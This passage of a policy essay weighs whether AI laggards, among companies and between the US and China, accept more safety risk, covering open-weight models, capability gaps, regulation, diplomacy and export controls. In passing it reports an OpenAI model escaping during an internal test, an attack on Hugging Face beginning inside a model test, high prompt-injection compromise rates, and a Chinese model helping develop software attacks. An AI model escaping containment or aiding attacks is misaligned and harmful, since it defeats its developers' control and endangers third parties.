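Companies also differ in their values and resources. Anthropic's founders made safety part of the company's purpose from the start, so its high rating doesn't show how being ahead affects a company. Money also helps, because safety teams compete with other research for staff and computing power. But it can't fully explain the ratings, since Meta and xAI are both rich and score far below Anthropic.

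Comparing companies at the same level of capability, instead of on the same date, would deal with some of these problems. We could compare the leader's safeguards when its models reached a certain level with a laggard's safeguards when its own models reached that level some months later. The laggard would have an advantage, because it could copy methods the leader had already developed. If it still kept a smaller safety margin, we couldn't explain that by a difference in how dangerous the two companies' models were.

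Open-weight models allow a rough version of this comparison. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers that make a model work, so anyone can run a copy. Epoch AI estimates that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by four months on average. The developer of an open-weight model can't monitor every user, stop a user who misuses a copy, or withdraw the copies if it discovers a danger. People who download the model can also train the safeguards out of it. So when an open-weight model reaches the level of an earlier closed model, its release usually leaves a smaller safety margin than the closed model's did.

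This is better evidence than the ratings that laggards take fewer safety precautions, because capability is roughly equal and the missing safeguard is easy to identify. But being behind may not be the reason. A company that is behind may publish its model's weights to win users who wouldn't pay for a second-best model, but companies can also publish weights because they believe in open research or because it helps another part of their business. In Gray Swan's tests, the model most vulnerable to prompt injection was an open one from Nvidia, which was compromised 94.3% of the time. Nvidia earns most of its money from chips, which it can sell to both the leader and the laggards.

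## What the United States and China have done

Unlike a company, a government can order tests, ban a product or cut off a rival's supply of chips. If laggards take more risks with safety, we would expect China to accept more risk from AI than the United States does, because Chinese models trail American ones.

### How far behind China is

Evaluators usually measure the gap in months, by finding the older American model that a new Chinese one matches and counting the time between the two releases. Epoch AI does this with its broad index. CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI models, examined DeepSeek V4 Pro in five fields, and its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) covers another leading open-weight model. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which covers only hacking and related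 skills.

| Source | Chinese models | Abilities tested | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | The best since 2023 | Broad index | 7 on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five fields, including mathematics and software | About 8 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Overall | About 6 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | About 4 |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Hacking | 4 to 7 |

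For most of 2025 AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months in hacking, so Chinese developers seem to have caught up somewhat. But GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro match American models from before April 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps AISI has recorded. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July, reached step 17 of 32 on average in a simulated attack on a company network, while the best American models reached 28.5, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

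The size of the gap depends heavily on who chooses the tests. V4 Pro was only about two months behind on the results DeepSeek published. CAISI committed to its tests in advance and kept some of them private, which makes them harder to train for, but CAISI is also part of the leading country's government. Caixin Global (2026) reported near parity based on Stanford University's AI Index, which puts the best American and Chinese models 2.7% apart. Models with such close scores can still be months apart, because a small difference in score can take a long time to close. For example, the four-month gap between open and closed models on Epoch AI's index is only eight points, or about 5% of the leading score.

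The gap between unreleased models may be wider. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds about two months to Epoch AI's average, because American companies often keep their best models in-house for months while Chinese companies tend to rush theirs out.

Which country is ahead also depends on what is measured. According to the estimate ChinaTalk uses, American companies have roughly 16 times as much computing power as Chinese ones, but the AI Index puts China ahead in robots and research papers. A country can trail in its best model and still lead in putting ordinary models to work. If China's leaders mainly want that lead, they may not think they are losing the race that American officials describe.

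### Rules on content and rules on catastrophe

China trails the United States in AI but has stricter rules on what AI services may show the public, and it is evidently willing to make its companies give up products. Under its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* (2023), a company must pass a security assessment and register its algorithms before it launches a public service that could sway opinion. It must also keep the output in line with "core socialist values". Regulators have since required labels on AI-generated content. Rules on humanlike chatbots took effect in July 2026, and the South China Morning Post reported that ByteDance and Alibaba would disable their custom humanlike agents ahead of them.

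These rules do much less to prevent disasters. The Interim Measures exempt research that a company hasn't offered to the public, so they probably wouldn't apply to a model that escaped during an internal test, as an OpenAI model did in July. China's *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* (2025) covers loss of human control and help with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, but it is non-binding guidance.

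Strict rules on political content don't seem to have made Chinese models equally careful about weapons. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models it tested, though less often than other Chinese models. The model refused most openly malicious requests about hacking, but it never refused in ten tests that asked it to help develop software attacks. CAISI ran its own copy of the model, so the tests didn't include any filters that Z.ai applies to its own service.

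Federal law in the United States places few limits on AI companies in either area. President Trump's order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme for developers to give the government access to a new model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that the order explicitly doesn't authorise compulsory licensing. Officials finalised the testing framework in August but didn't publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). On 29 September Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a White House accord that has no legal force. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board.

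California and New York have gone further. Since January 2026, California has required the largest AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risk and to report serious incidents. New York's law takes effect in January 2027. These are the clearest binding rules on catastrophic AI risk in either country, though they mostly require disclosure and don't limit how dangerous an AI system can be.

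China is therefore stricter on content, but on catastrophic risk both national governments rely mainly on guidance and voluntary promises. American companies build the more capable models, so equally loose rules would leave more danger from American models.

Congress may change this. The American AI Security Act, a bill introduced on 10 November, would require the National Security Agency to review powerful models before release, normally within 30 days. Developers could release a model if the government missed its deadline. Another bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), it covers only systems that companies offer to others, and only incidents outside structured testing. It therefore has much the same gap as the Chinese rules. An incident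 like the attack on Hugging Face, which began inside a test of an unreleased model, could fall outside it.

### What the two governments say to each other

In September, around the time of the summit described in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". At a summit of Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November, he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" but said that the technology had some bad elements and needed careful management, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). President Xi has called for international cooperation instead. In Shenzhen he told Trump that their countries should work together to keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026),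 which cites Chinese state media.

These statements are weak evidence of how much risk each government would accept. The leader would give up more under shared limits than the laggard, so Trump would have a reason to resist them and Xi a reason to call for them even if both men worried equally about a disaster. Xi has also promoted open-source AI, which makes Chinese models popular abroad but means their developers cannot withdraw a dangerous one. The Trump administration's July 2025 AI plan also encourages open models.

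In September, the United States and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to open a channel for reporting AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are nearly identical except that the American one calls the technology "super intelligence". On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

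After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in major military decisions involving AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Biden and Xi had made a narrower agreement about nuclear weapons in 2024. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December. Nothing they have announced so far limits how fast either country trains or releases models.

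### The argument over export controls

The United States is also trying to keep China behind. The best Nvidia chip Chinese companies may buy is the second-tier H200. Another rule took effect on 19 November, the day of the Shenzhen meeting. It requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, where Chinese companies could otherwise use them through local data centres. American companies are exempt, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*.

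Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks a wider lead would allow more caution. He argues that if the United States slowed down by more than its lead, Chinese projects that hadn't slowed would overtake it. He therefore wants democracies to keep their lead over autocracies "as large as possible".

The best evidence for this view concerns how much a lead would allow American companies to slow down. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates that a 16-fold advantage in computing power should by itself put them about 13 months ahead. Chinese companies recover about 6.5 of those months through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. Halving a 16-fold advantage four times would eliminate it, so if each halving shortens the 13-month lead equally, each removes 3.25 months. American companies that gave up half their computing power would then still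 be about 3 months ahead if distillation still recovered 6.5 months for their rivals, or about 5 months ahead if it still recovered half the lead. ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could slow down without losing its lead, but acknowledges that evidence on distillation is scarce.

ChinaTalk also argues that holding models back for longer safety tests might barely reduce the leader's advantage. If American companies delayed every release by six months, Chinese companies would have to wait six months longer for new models to copy. The delay would give testers more time, but it wouldn't slow the development of more dangerous models inside the companies.

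A leader with room to slow down may not use it. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian reports asking people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough and getting no clear answer. Qian thinks the fear of China is sustained by supposed advantages that matter little at the frontier. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, for instance, but lacks the advanced chips to turn it into computing power. The conversations are only anecdotes, but they are consistent with the record since 2023. The United States has led by an average of seven months and has not adopted a binding federal safety rule. David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser, saw a lead of six to nine months as a reason to hurry. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* quotes him as saying that "every month counts". ChinaTalk, by contrast, thinks a lead of almost the same size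 leaves room to slow down.

Other analysts worry about what the laggard would do. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a hostile laggard with fairly capable technology cuts corners. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that a state whose rival seemed about to dominate it through AI would sabotage the rival's projects. Export controls could therefore discourage China from taking risks by reducing its chance of winning a gamble, but also encourage it to take them by making it more hostile. Beijing said it was strongly dissatisfied with the November rule and threatened countermeasures.

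There is little sign of such a gamble so far. Chinese companies have apparently stayed close mainly by following the leader. ChinaTalk describes a campaign in which Alibaba collected 151 million exchanges to improve its models at software engineering and other long tasks. In Cabral's model, this is joining the leader's path rather than gambling on a different one. But following is getting harder. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that new defences have cut the data available for distillation by 90% to 99%, and *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the gap could widen to nine months. If Chinese companies can neither copy the leader nor buy enough chips, cutting tests may become more attractive.

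### Position, political system or fear

Being ahead or behind explains the record poorly, because American policy has changed while the United States has stayed ahead. In October 2023 President Biden ordered the developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, as the Republican Party had promised six months earlier. The repeal therefore can't have been a response to DeepSeek's R1, the model that alarmed American investors, which was released the same day. Policy may change again for domestic reasons. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), although a Republican president can still veto their bills.

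China's political system is the simplest explanation for its content rules. The Communist Party controlled what people could publish long before chatbots existed, and would presumably regulate chatbots even if China were ahead in AI. The political system doesn't explain why China has done less about catastrophic risk, since a government that can make companies withdraw chatbots could also make them test whether their models could help someone make biological weapons.

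Fear of being overtaken, or of never catching up, may account for some of that. The April 2023 draft of China's Interim Measures had no exemption for unreleased research. Regulators added one by July, when Chinese companies were trying to catch up with ChatGPT, though the regulators may just have been responding to industry. In the United States, the fear is explicit in the arguments of Sacks and Bessent, who said in November that American companies' lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. But the administration dislikes regulation, so it would probably have resisted these rules anyway, and it may mention China because the argument persuades people.

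Domestic politics therefore best explains the differences between the two countries' rules, and fear helps explain why neither government offers to slow down on its own. With only one leader and one laggard, the effect of any other difference between the countries could be mistaken for an effect of position. Even if position had no effect, the laggard would be the laxer of the two about half the time. It would be more informative to compare one country's rules before and after its position changed, such as China's rules before and after a Chinese model took the lead.
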